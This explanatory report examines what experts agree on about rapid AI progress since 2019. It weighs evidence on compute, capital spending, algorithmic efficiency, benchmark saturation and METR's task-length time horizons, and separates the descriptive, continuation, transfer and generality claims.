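# Rapid AI progress: what experts agree on and where they dispute extrapolating it

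## What is agreed about AI progress and what is not

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019 has come mainly from general-purpose systems, which learn patterns from very large collections of text, images and computer code and can then hold a conversation, write software or answer science questions. Researchers track this progress by the resources developers put into the systems, the systems' test scores, and the length of the tasks they can finish on their own. All three have risen steeply. Most experts accept this, including many who don't expect dramatic consequences.

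People on both sides of the debate over AI progress tend to conflate four claims. The descriptive claim is that AI inputs, test scores and the length of tasks AI can complete have grown quickly since 2019. This is the only claim purely about the past, and the only one on which experts come close to agreeing. The continuation claim is that these trends will go on at a similar or faster pace. The transfer claim is that gains on tests produce matching gains in real work and the economy. The generality claim is that the present line of development leads to general intelligence.

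### Basic terms

"Compute" means computational resources, chiefly the chips and data centres that AI runs on. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer uses to train a model, that is, to adjust the strength of its internal connections until its output improves. Developers can also use compute after training, by letting the model work through intermediate steps before it answers a question. Much of the improvement during 2025 came from this later use.

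A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Any benchmark can become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen fast. In January 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised the number of long tasks (those that would take a person eight hours or more) in its main test suite from 14 to 31. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

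Unlike a chatbot, which replies to messages, an AI agent pursues a goal with little or no supervision. It opens files, browses the web, runs code, looks at the result and tries again. The best-known measure for agents is the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need, regardless of how long the AI takes. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best systems in late 2025 at just over two hours for 50% success and about half an hour for 80%.

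Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. Bengio and colleagues use the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, which is adequate as a first approximation. Other writers require more or less than this, and some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from these different definitions.

### One sentence, four claims

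A typical sentence from the debate is "Task length doubles every few months, so AI will do a month's work by 2028." Anyone who says this is making all four claims, although it sounds like one inference from one fact.

The length of tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled every few months. Bengio and colleagues report that it doubled about every seven months, averaged over six years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, gives four months. To establish such a figure, researchers need tasks that skilled people have timed, scoring that a system cannot easily cheat, and enough hard tasks that the newest systems still fail some of them. The two figures differ on how fast task length has grown, but both show that it has grown.

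The speaker, however, said "doubles", and the present tense slips in the continuation claim. Some arithmetic shows how much rests on it. The months needed to reach a target are

months = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ starting length).

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from half-hour tasks, the length AI systems could complete with 80% success at the end of 2025, to month-long tasks takes 8.4 doublings. That would take until late 2030 at seven months per doubling, or until autumn 2028 at four months. At 50% success, the starting point is two hours and only 6.4 doublings are needed, which gives the second half of 2029 or early 2028. So "by 2028" holds only with the faster doubling time, whichever success rate is used. This arithmetic is not evidence that the doubling will continue. That depends on whether chips, electricity, data and investors' money continue to be available,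 and whether better algorithms, or AI systems that help with the research, could make up for a shortfall.

The phrase "a month's work" relies on the transfer claim, that results on test tasks carry over to real jobs. The measurements concern test tasks that would take a person a month and that have clear instructions and a definite answer. Bengio and colleagues point out that these tasks leave out much of what makes software work messy, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others. Records of real jobs would be better evidence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published some from its own research staff, which the Russian technology site ixbt.com summarises in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in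 March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. This is fast improvement on real work, but it is very uneven. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they hand over as the models got better, so a trend line drawn through these numbers could mislead.

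The remaining claim, about generality, is implicit in the words "AI will do", which don't specify the kind of work. The horizon figures come largely from software and research engineering, where a computer can check the answer. A claim about work in general needs evidence from tasks where success is hard to define or slow to show. METR included a few such tasks in its update of November 2026. In one, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A single failure of this kind does not refute the generality claim, which is about where present methods lead and allows for weaknesses along the way. The relevant evidence is whether successive models get better at such tasks, and how quickly.

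### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is the closest thing to a shared statement of what experts accept. Governments commissioned the series at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of this edition. Over 100 experts contributed, and the advisory panel has one nominee each from 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (Bengio 2026, abstract). The contributing experts had full discretion over the content.

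The contributors include people on both sides of the dispute. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of dangers from very capable AI, served as senior advisers. So did the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, two of the better-known skeptics. The writing group included both Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's frequent co-author, and Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development. However, Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, and the nominated panel gave only technical feedback.

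Experts describe AI capabilities as "improving faster than many experts anticipated", and they report the strongest improvements in mathematics, coding and work without supervision. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, enough for a gold medal. Leading models scored above 90% on a set of undergraduate-level examinations and above 80% on a graduate-level science test. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before.

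Bengio and colleagues call current AI systems "jagged" because they do well at some hard things and badly at some easy ones. A model that answers expert questions in chemistry may miscount the objects in a picture, and an unexpected pop-up on a website can derail an agent's task. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful a system will be in practice. Because the shared document itself raises this doubt about whether test performance transfers to practical use, it is hard to dismiss as a skeptics' talking point.

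All of this rests on evidence from before December 2025, and some of it is now out of date. When Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, the report's chair and lead writers, issued an interim update to the previous edition, they conceded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not keep up.

About the future the document offers a range and declines to choose within it. The OECD drew up four scenarios for 2030, each with a precedent from another technology:

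- Progress stalls. AI does quickly many things that take people hours, but it stays unreliable and needs a good deal of human checking. Passenger aircraft are the precedent: their speed climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.
- Progress slows. AI becomes a useful assistant that can carry out longer tasks on a computer but struggles to learn new skills. The discovery of antibiotics went this way after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones.
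- Progress continues. AI works like an expert collaborator and finishes many professional tasks that would take a person a month, so long as the work is digital and people set the direction. Here the precedent is Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years over five decades.
- Progress accelerates. AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, and pursues broad goals that it can revise as circumstances change. DNA sequencing improved in this way between 2000 and 2020, as new methods replaced old ones.

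Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and find "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. The claim about a month's work by 2028 is bold compared with this range, because it puts a central feature of the third scenario about two years earlier than the scenario does.

Events since February have given people who expect acceleration more evidence to cite. METR estimated in November that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust.

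Other expert bodies separate established progress from uncertain forecasts in roughly the same way. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarises the latest findings of a panel that reviews the field every five years. Its members call the pace of the past five years unprecedented, but they discuss the next five only on the condition that this pace holds, and they note that developers are running into limits on data and compute. In its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes the growth in capabilities as given and warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with it. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* goes somewhat further, listing as a finding that capabilities will continue to increase, while treating how far and how fast as uncertain.

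### How the claims come apart

People can agree that AI has progressed rapidly and still deny that it will continue to do so. An engineer in 1960 could have agreed that airliners had become much faster every decade and correctly expected this to stop. Similarly, people who think AI will run short of data or money can doubt that rapid progress will continue, but they have no reason to dispute the past figures.

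Some experts accept that AI's benchmark scores will keep rising but doubt that its practical usefulness will rise with them. The best illustration is a 2025 essay that two opposed groups wrote together, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. One group had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon transforms the world. The other, Kapoor and Narayanan, expects AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems would saturate every capability benchmark that the leading developers were citing when the essay was written. Kapoor and Narayanan do not think this would show very much, because they think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they do not measure well the ability they are supposed to measure. A system with superhuman scores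 on software problems might still be unable to replace a software engineer. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* group agrees that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but disputes its size.

In the OECD's third scenario, AI does month-long professional projects while people still decide what the projects are for. Someone could expect this much transfer to real work and still think the same methods will never produce a system that can learn any job as people do.

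Accepting one of these claims also does not always require accepting the others. The *AI 2027* group holds the generality claim but expects AI to spread through the economy fairly gradually until AGI arrives. At the time of the Asterisk essay, its members thought early 2029 would probably look much like the present, with most people still in their jobs. Their median dates for AGI, on a demanding definition, ranged from 2030 to 2035. Slow economic adoption of AI today is therefore weaker evidence against their view than it might seem.

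The table gives the centre of each main camp. Individuals within a camp differ, sometimes a good deal.

| Camp | Descriptive claim | Continuation claim | Transfer claim | Generality claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trends will hold or speed up | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, with some lag | Accepts |
| Growth will slow | Accepts | Denies | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| AI will spread slowly | Accepts | Accepts for test scores | Denies, or expects it to take decades | Doubts |
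| Current methods will fall short | Accepts | Divided | Accepts for some kinds of work | Denies |

Agreement on the descriptive claim is wide but not universal, despite the column of "Accepts". Some of the rise in scores may not reflect ability, because models' training data sometimes includes the test questions, and Bengio and colleagues note that most developers do not track or disclose this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calls the capabilities of current AI impressive, but he argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the task-length charts mislead about what AI can do now, as well as about what it will do later. METR's own researchers acknowledge part of the difficulty in the title of their November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder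 to measure*. Naam's objection does not contradict the descriptive claim if that claim covers only inputs and test results. But people who take "task length" to mean the length of real jobs that AI can do have already assumed the transfer claim, which experts dispute.

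## How fast computing power, spending and efficiency have grown

The descriptive claim covers both what developers put into AI systems and what the systems can do. The inputs are easier to measure, though some are harder than others. Listed companies have to report their spending, and outsiders can roughly count chips and data centres. The compute used for a single model is usually a trade secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, is calculated as the growth left over after accounting for the other inputs. The errors grow in the same order, from roughly 15% for spending to a factor of 20 for algorithmic efficiency.

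### Capital spending and chip sales

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spend more on AI data centres than anyone else. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, uses their quarterly accounts to calculate that their combined capital spending was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year, about 2.9 times their 2024 total, which would be growth of roughly 1.7 times a year.

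The main source of error is the definition of capital spending. Amazon's $78.7 billion for the quarter includes warehouses, and its cloud division accounts for only $51.1 billion of it. Meta owns a fifth of two data-centre projects that it will later rent, and Fitzgerald does not know whether its share will be counted as capital spending. In February, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that compiles data on AI, projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter. The actual figure by its own measure was $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Fitzgerald's totals imply only about $130 billion for that quarter, presumably because he counts different companies or leases. The two counts therefore differ by about $26 billion, far more than the $1 billion by which Epoch's forecast missed. Higher prices also explain part of the growth. Meta raised its budget in April partly because components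 had become more expensive, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026).

Spending can also be checked against chip makers' revenue. Nvidia, the largest of them, took in $51.2 billion from data-centre customers in the quarter to October 2025, up 66% on the year before, according to NVIDIA (2025). Growth sped up to 110% in the same quarter a year later, when data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

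To estimate computing power from sales, Epoch AI works out how many chips of each type the main makers have sold. It uses earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It then converts the counts into "H100-equivalents". The H100 is an Nvidia chip with an advertised speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, and a chip with twice that speed counts as two, according to Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

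The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026. In 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, it grew about sixfold a year. Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

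The figure of 2.5 fits Nvidia's accounts reasonably well. Epoch estimates that a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year, and multiplying the 1.66 from Nvidia's accounts by 1.49 gives 2.5. The same calculation for the latest year gives 3.1, which would mean faster growth, but performance per dollar improves in spurts, so one year's figure may be far from the average.

The choice of unit matters more than any of this. Advertised chip speed leaves out memory and the links between chips, which limit how fast a data centre can run AI agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on Epoch's index that includes both, while 8-bit speed alone grew 2.6-fold.

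World totals are also a poor guide to how much computing power the companies that build the most capable models have. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, and an Epoch researcher's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of them.

Outsiders used to depend on leaks for an individual developer's spending figures. Then in October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* gives the total for 2025 as $7.3 billion. Epoch AI's estimate for that year, based on press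 reports, was close at $6.8 billion, about 7% too low if the two figures cover the same things. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* now estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 each year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3.

The prospectus is a much poorer guide to what Anthropic will buy in future. Reuters reported at least $518 billion of planned spending from an earlier confidential draft, and MarketWatch calculated up to $807 billion from the public one. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out that the two figures use different bases and that the larger one mixes firm commitments with potential spending. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives $900.9 billion. Some of this spending is not firmly committed. For example, Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceXAI, worth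 up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. These sums are plans, so they bear on the claim that growth will continue, although people sometimes quote them as evidence of how fast AI is growing.

### Data centres and clusters

Epoch tracks the largest data centres using satellite images, building permits and company statements. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the largest was a Google site with the equivalent of about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of about 1.5 million. The biggest sites now draw close to a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes.

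Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025 for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months. The number of chips in a system and the speed of each chip contributed equally, each growing about 1.6 times a year. Power needs and hardware costs both doubled about once a year. The researchers estimated that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so their totals are unreliable, but the trend among the leading systems depends on the largest machines, which are hard to hide. The nine-month doubling time is compatible with one of seven months, given the different periods and units.

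AI developers sometimes use data centers that other companies own. Epoch's table lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. Estimates of each developer's compute therefore have to start from information other than the size of sites. OpenAI has disclosed that the electrical power of the compute it uses rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later. An Epoch researcher's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total compute.

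### Training compute

There are two ways to estimate how much compute went into training a model. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable strengths of a network's internal connections, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. When the network processes a token, it does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six for each token.

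Meta published the necessary figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, which is what 16,384 chips would supply in about 78 days, or 6.8 million seconds. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision Meta used. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Meta achieved about 40% of the peak:

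16,384 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × (6.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The two results differ by about 16%. The gap can be much wider when the information is less complete, but a twofold error for one model hardly affects a trend that covers several powers of ten.

The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times. Epoch AI describes the total rise as roughly 10,000-fold. Its cost estimates imply a similar rate, since training spending has grown 3.5 times a year and performance per dollar 1.49 times, which together give 5.2 times the compute. Some of the growth comes from longer training runs, which developers have extended about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI does not expect runs longer than about nine months to be worthwhile.

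Both methods are hard to apply to the leading models of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts or token counts, so outsiders can't use the first formula. It also fits current practice less well than it did in 2024, because developers now put a good deal of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating an attempt takes fewer operations per token than learning from it, and many attempts are never used for learning, so a single token count is no longer enough to estimate the total compute.

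The hardware formula requires knowing which chips trained which model, and for how long. Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not say how the company divides it between training and research, so one can estimate at most a ceiling. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. If an H100-hour cost $2, a plausible assumption, and utilisation were 40%, that money would buy about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But it also paid for experiments, abandoned runs and staff using Claude to write code, so the largest single run could easily be a tenth of that.

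Epoch's summary of its findings lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Another year of fivefold growth would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is below the ceiling for Anthropic, but nobody outside the companies can say whether any model has used that much compute. The fivefold rate is therefore well supported up to about 2025, but for 2026 it is largely inferred from spending and chips.

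### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers also get more out of the same compute by improving network designs, data and training methods, lately with some help from AI. Researchers can't measure these gains directly, so they estimate how much of models' overall improvement comes from extra compute and attribute the rest to algorithms. Any error in measuring the overall improvement or compute's share of it therefore carries over into the estimate for algorithms. Economists measure technical progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that capital and labour do not explain.

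Studies usually report efficiency gains as a reduction in the computation needed to reach a given score. If one model needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach that score and a model a year later needs 2 × 10²⁴, efficiency has risen fivefold. Published rates of improvement for language models range from about 3 times to about 60 times a year.

The low figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They compared how well more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word of a standard text. The compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved about every eight months, which means efficiency grew 2.8 times a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to growth of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. At the end of 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Epoch researchers, estimated the rate again using scores from many benchmarks placed on one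 scale. The new estimates were higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

The high figure is from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. In his December 2025 post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he estimates how much less compute later models need to match an earlier leading model's score.

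Much of the gap arises because the estimates answer different questions. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is attainable and often knows roughly how someone else attained it. It can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model's total excludes the compute that went into the large model, so the saving looks bigger than it would for a developer starting from nothing. Benchmark scores widen the gap, because developers can target the skills a benchmark covers more easily than they can target next-word prediction across ordinary text. Scher's figure may be about right for how quickly a capability becomes cheap enough for many developers to reproduce, but it is a poor guide to how quickly the best developers extend what is possible, for which the lower estimates are more accurate.

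Even the lower estimates may partly reflect growth in scale as well as better algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the work of Ho and colleagues implies for 2012–2023. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and found that these inventions explained less than a 10-fold gain. Other inventions in the literature added less than another 10-fold. Most of the remaining gain depended on scale. The advantage of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, over the older design it replaced grows from modest in small models to very large in big ones.

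As a hypothetical example, suppose the older design needs compute proportional to C^1.2 to match a transformer trained with compute C. The saving is then proportional to C^0.2, so raising C from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ increases it 10-fold without any new invention. A statistical analysis that assumes a fixed saving for each invention will count this increase as algorithmic progress, although it came from using more compute. When Gundlach and colleagues exclude the part that depends on scale, the remaining gain is under 100-fold in eleven years, or about 1.5 times a year.

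Forecasters often multiply the growth of compute by the growth of efficiency to get the growth of "effective compute", so their forecasts depend heavily on which efficiency estimate they use. If compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year with the low estimate and 300-fold with the high one. If the efficiency gains depend on scale, multiplying the two rates is itself suspect, because a slowdown in compute would also slow the measured progress in algorithms.

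### The price of a fixed capability

This input is less well measured than public prices make it seem. AI companies charge businesses by the token, and Epoch found in March 2025 that the price per token of a model that can reach a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. This wide range mainly shows how much the estimate depends on the starting point. The steepest falls came in the most recent and shortest stretches of data, where a single cheap new model can determine the trend.

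A finished task can still cost more when the price per token falls, because newer models write out long intermediate reasoning and so use more tokens. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that answers to benchmark questions were getting longer. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens to answer a question, while a new one costs $1 per million and uses 30,000. The price per token has fallen by 90%, but the answer now costs 3 cents instead of 2.

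Another study by Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* (2025), avoids this problem by using the cost of running a whole benchmark. The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, which is close to the estimate of Ho and colleagues. The agreement is encouraging, although Gundlach's figure concerns the cost of running models and Ho's concerns the cost of training them.

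Evidence on how the cost of real tasks has changed is thin and comes mostly from the companies selling the models. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5. Both reductions came from a combination of lower prices and better efficiency. To measure the trend themselves, buyers would need records of what they paid for comparable finished jobs over several years, including the cost of failed attempts and of the time people spent checking the work. Hardly anyone has published such records.

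Prices can also be a poor guide to costs. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the compute that served its customers. A year later it kept 85 cents. The cost of serving a dollar's worth of sales had thus fallen about sixfold, but Anthropic's price list would show little of this. Efficiency may not explain all of the fall, because Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, and a shortage can also keep prices up while costs drop. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch estimated in the spring of 2026 that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing threefold to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold.

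### Which figures are in dispute

| Input | Growth per year | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four largest spenders | 1.8× in the latest year | Definitions differ | Uncontested |
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5× since 2024 | Depends on the unit | Uncontested |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3× since 2024 | Ownership does not show use | Uncontested |
| Training compute up to 2025 | 5× (4–6×) | Covers only models that outsiders can estimate | Uncontested |
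| Training compute in 2026 | Unknown | Developers publish too little | Agreed in direction only |
| Price of a given benchmark score | 5–10×, or far more per token | Depends on the benchmark and the score | Agreed in direction only |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3–60× | Inferred as a remainder | Direction agreed, size disputed |
| Efficiency gains that do not depend on scale | Perhaps 1.5× | Rests on experiments with small models | Disputed |
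| Price of a completed real task | No reliable series | Evidence comes mostly from sellers | Disputed |

"Uncontested" here refers to the rough size of the growth. Skeptics and enthusiasts quote the same company accounts and mostly the same Epoch series. The first four rows are enough to show that AI's inputs have grown very fast, without counting improvements in algorithms. Forecasts of what those inputs will produce usually depend on the efficiency figure as well, so its uncertainty carries over to them.

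## How fast test scores and task length have grown

To find out whether more computing power and better algorithms make AI systems more capable, researchers give successive models the same tests, but a test rarely stays useful for more than a year or two. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the old scores can't be compared with those on the harder test that replaces it. The result is a series of short, steep curves with no long trend. METR gets around this by measuring every task by how long it takes a person. Epoch AI instead uses statistics to put the results of many benchmarks on one scale.

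### How METR measures task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a METR paper by Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), introduced the time horizon. METR begins by timing people with relevant expertise. The original tasks ranged from 66 single-step software tasks, which take one to 30 seconds, to research problems on which experts could make progress in eight hours. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who completed it, or an estimate if nobody has.

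METR then runs an AI system on the tasks and scores its attempts automatically. METR's blog post on the paper reports that human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. The models of early 2025 completed nearly all tasks that took people less than four minutes and under a tenth of those that took more than about four hours. To summarise this decline, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success to near-certain failure as the logarithm of human time increases:

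probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which that probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve gives a probability of 0.8.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These values imply that b is about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. At that rate, the model would succeed on about 43% of eight-hour tasks. It can therefore fail at tasks shorter than its 50% horizon and complete some longer ones.

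METR plots the horizons of the best models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the calculation many times with random resamples of the tasks and of the models' attempts.

### The series since GPT-4

The first five rows of the table are METR's January 2026 estimates, based on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

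| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
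| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Roughly 16 hours | Very noisy |

The intervals widen because METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails, and it has few that the newest models fail. David Rein of METR wrote of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR is also least certain about the length of its longest tasks. In the January suite, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

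METR's doubling times depend on both the period and the set of tasks:

| Period | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With either set of tasks, growth looks faster in more recent periods. One likely cause is that developers began to use much more reinforcement learning in late 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and forecasts that the pace will drop once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute.

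The columns differ because METR changed the tasks, while the models stayed the same. The new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Since GPT-4 came earlier, these changes make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

This makes the evidence for acceleration weaker than it looks from the falling doubling times. On the original tasks, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 129–211 days, which overlaps heavily with the 162–223 days for the whole period. On the new tasks it is 107–161 days, which does not quite overlap. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure, which enthusiasts quote most often.

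### Are the human times right?

All of this depends on the people METR timed. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they were a very small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers. He also thinks the tasks are too contrived for us to learn much of substance from the chart, but that objection is about whether the results transfer to real work.

If METR's testers were slower than typical professionals, every horizon is too long. But if they were slower by the same factor on all tasks, correcting for this would lower the whole trend line without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, finds roughly this. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves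 out of its averages, would raise the horizons by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error that grows with task length could change the slope. ErnestScribbler notes that stronger testers may have worked on the harder tasks, which METR's public data cannot rule out. Their times would be shorter than an ordinary expert's, so METR would have underestimated the horizons of recent models, and the true growth would be faster than its line. METR could also have overestimated the length of the long tasks it didn't time, in which case the true growth would be slower.

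Even when measured accurately, the time a task takes humans might be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) instead estimates the relation from the data and finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger improvement.

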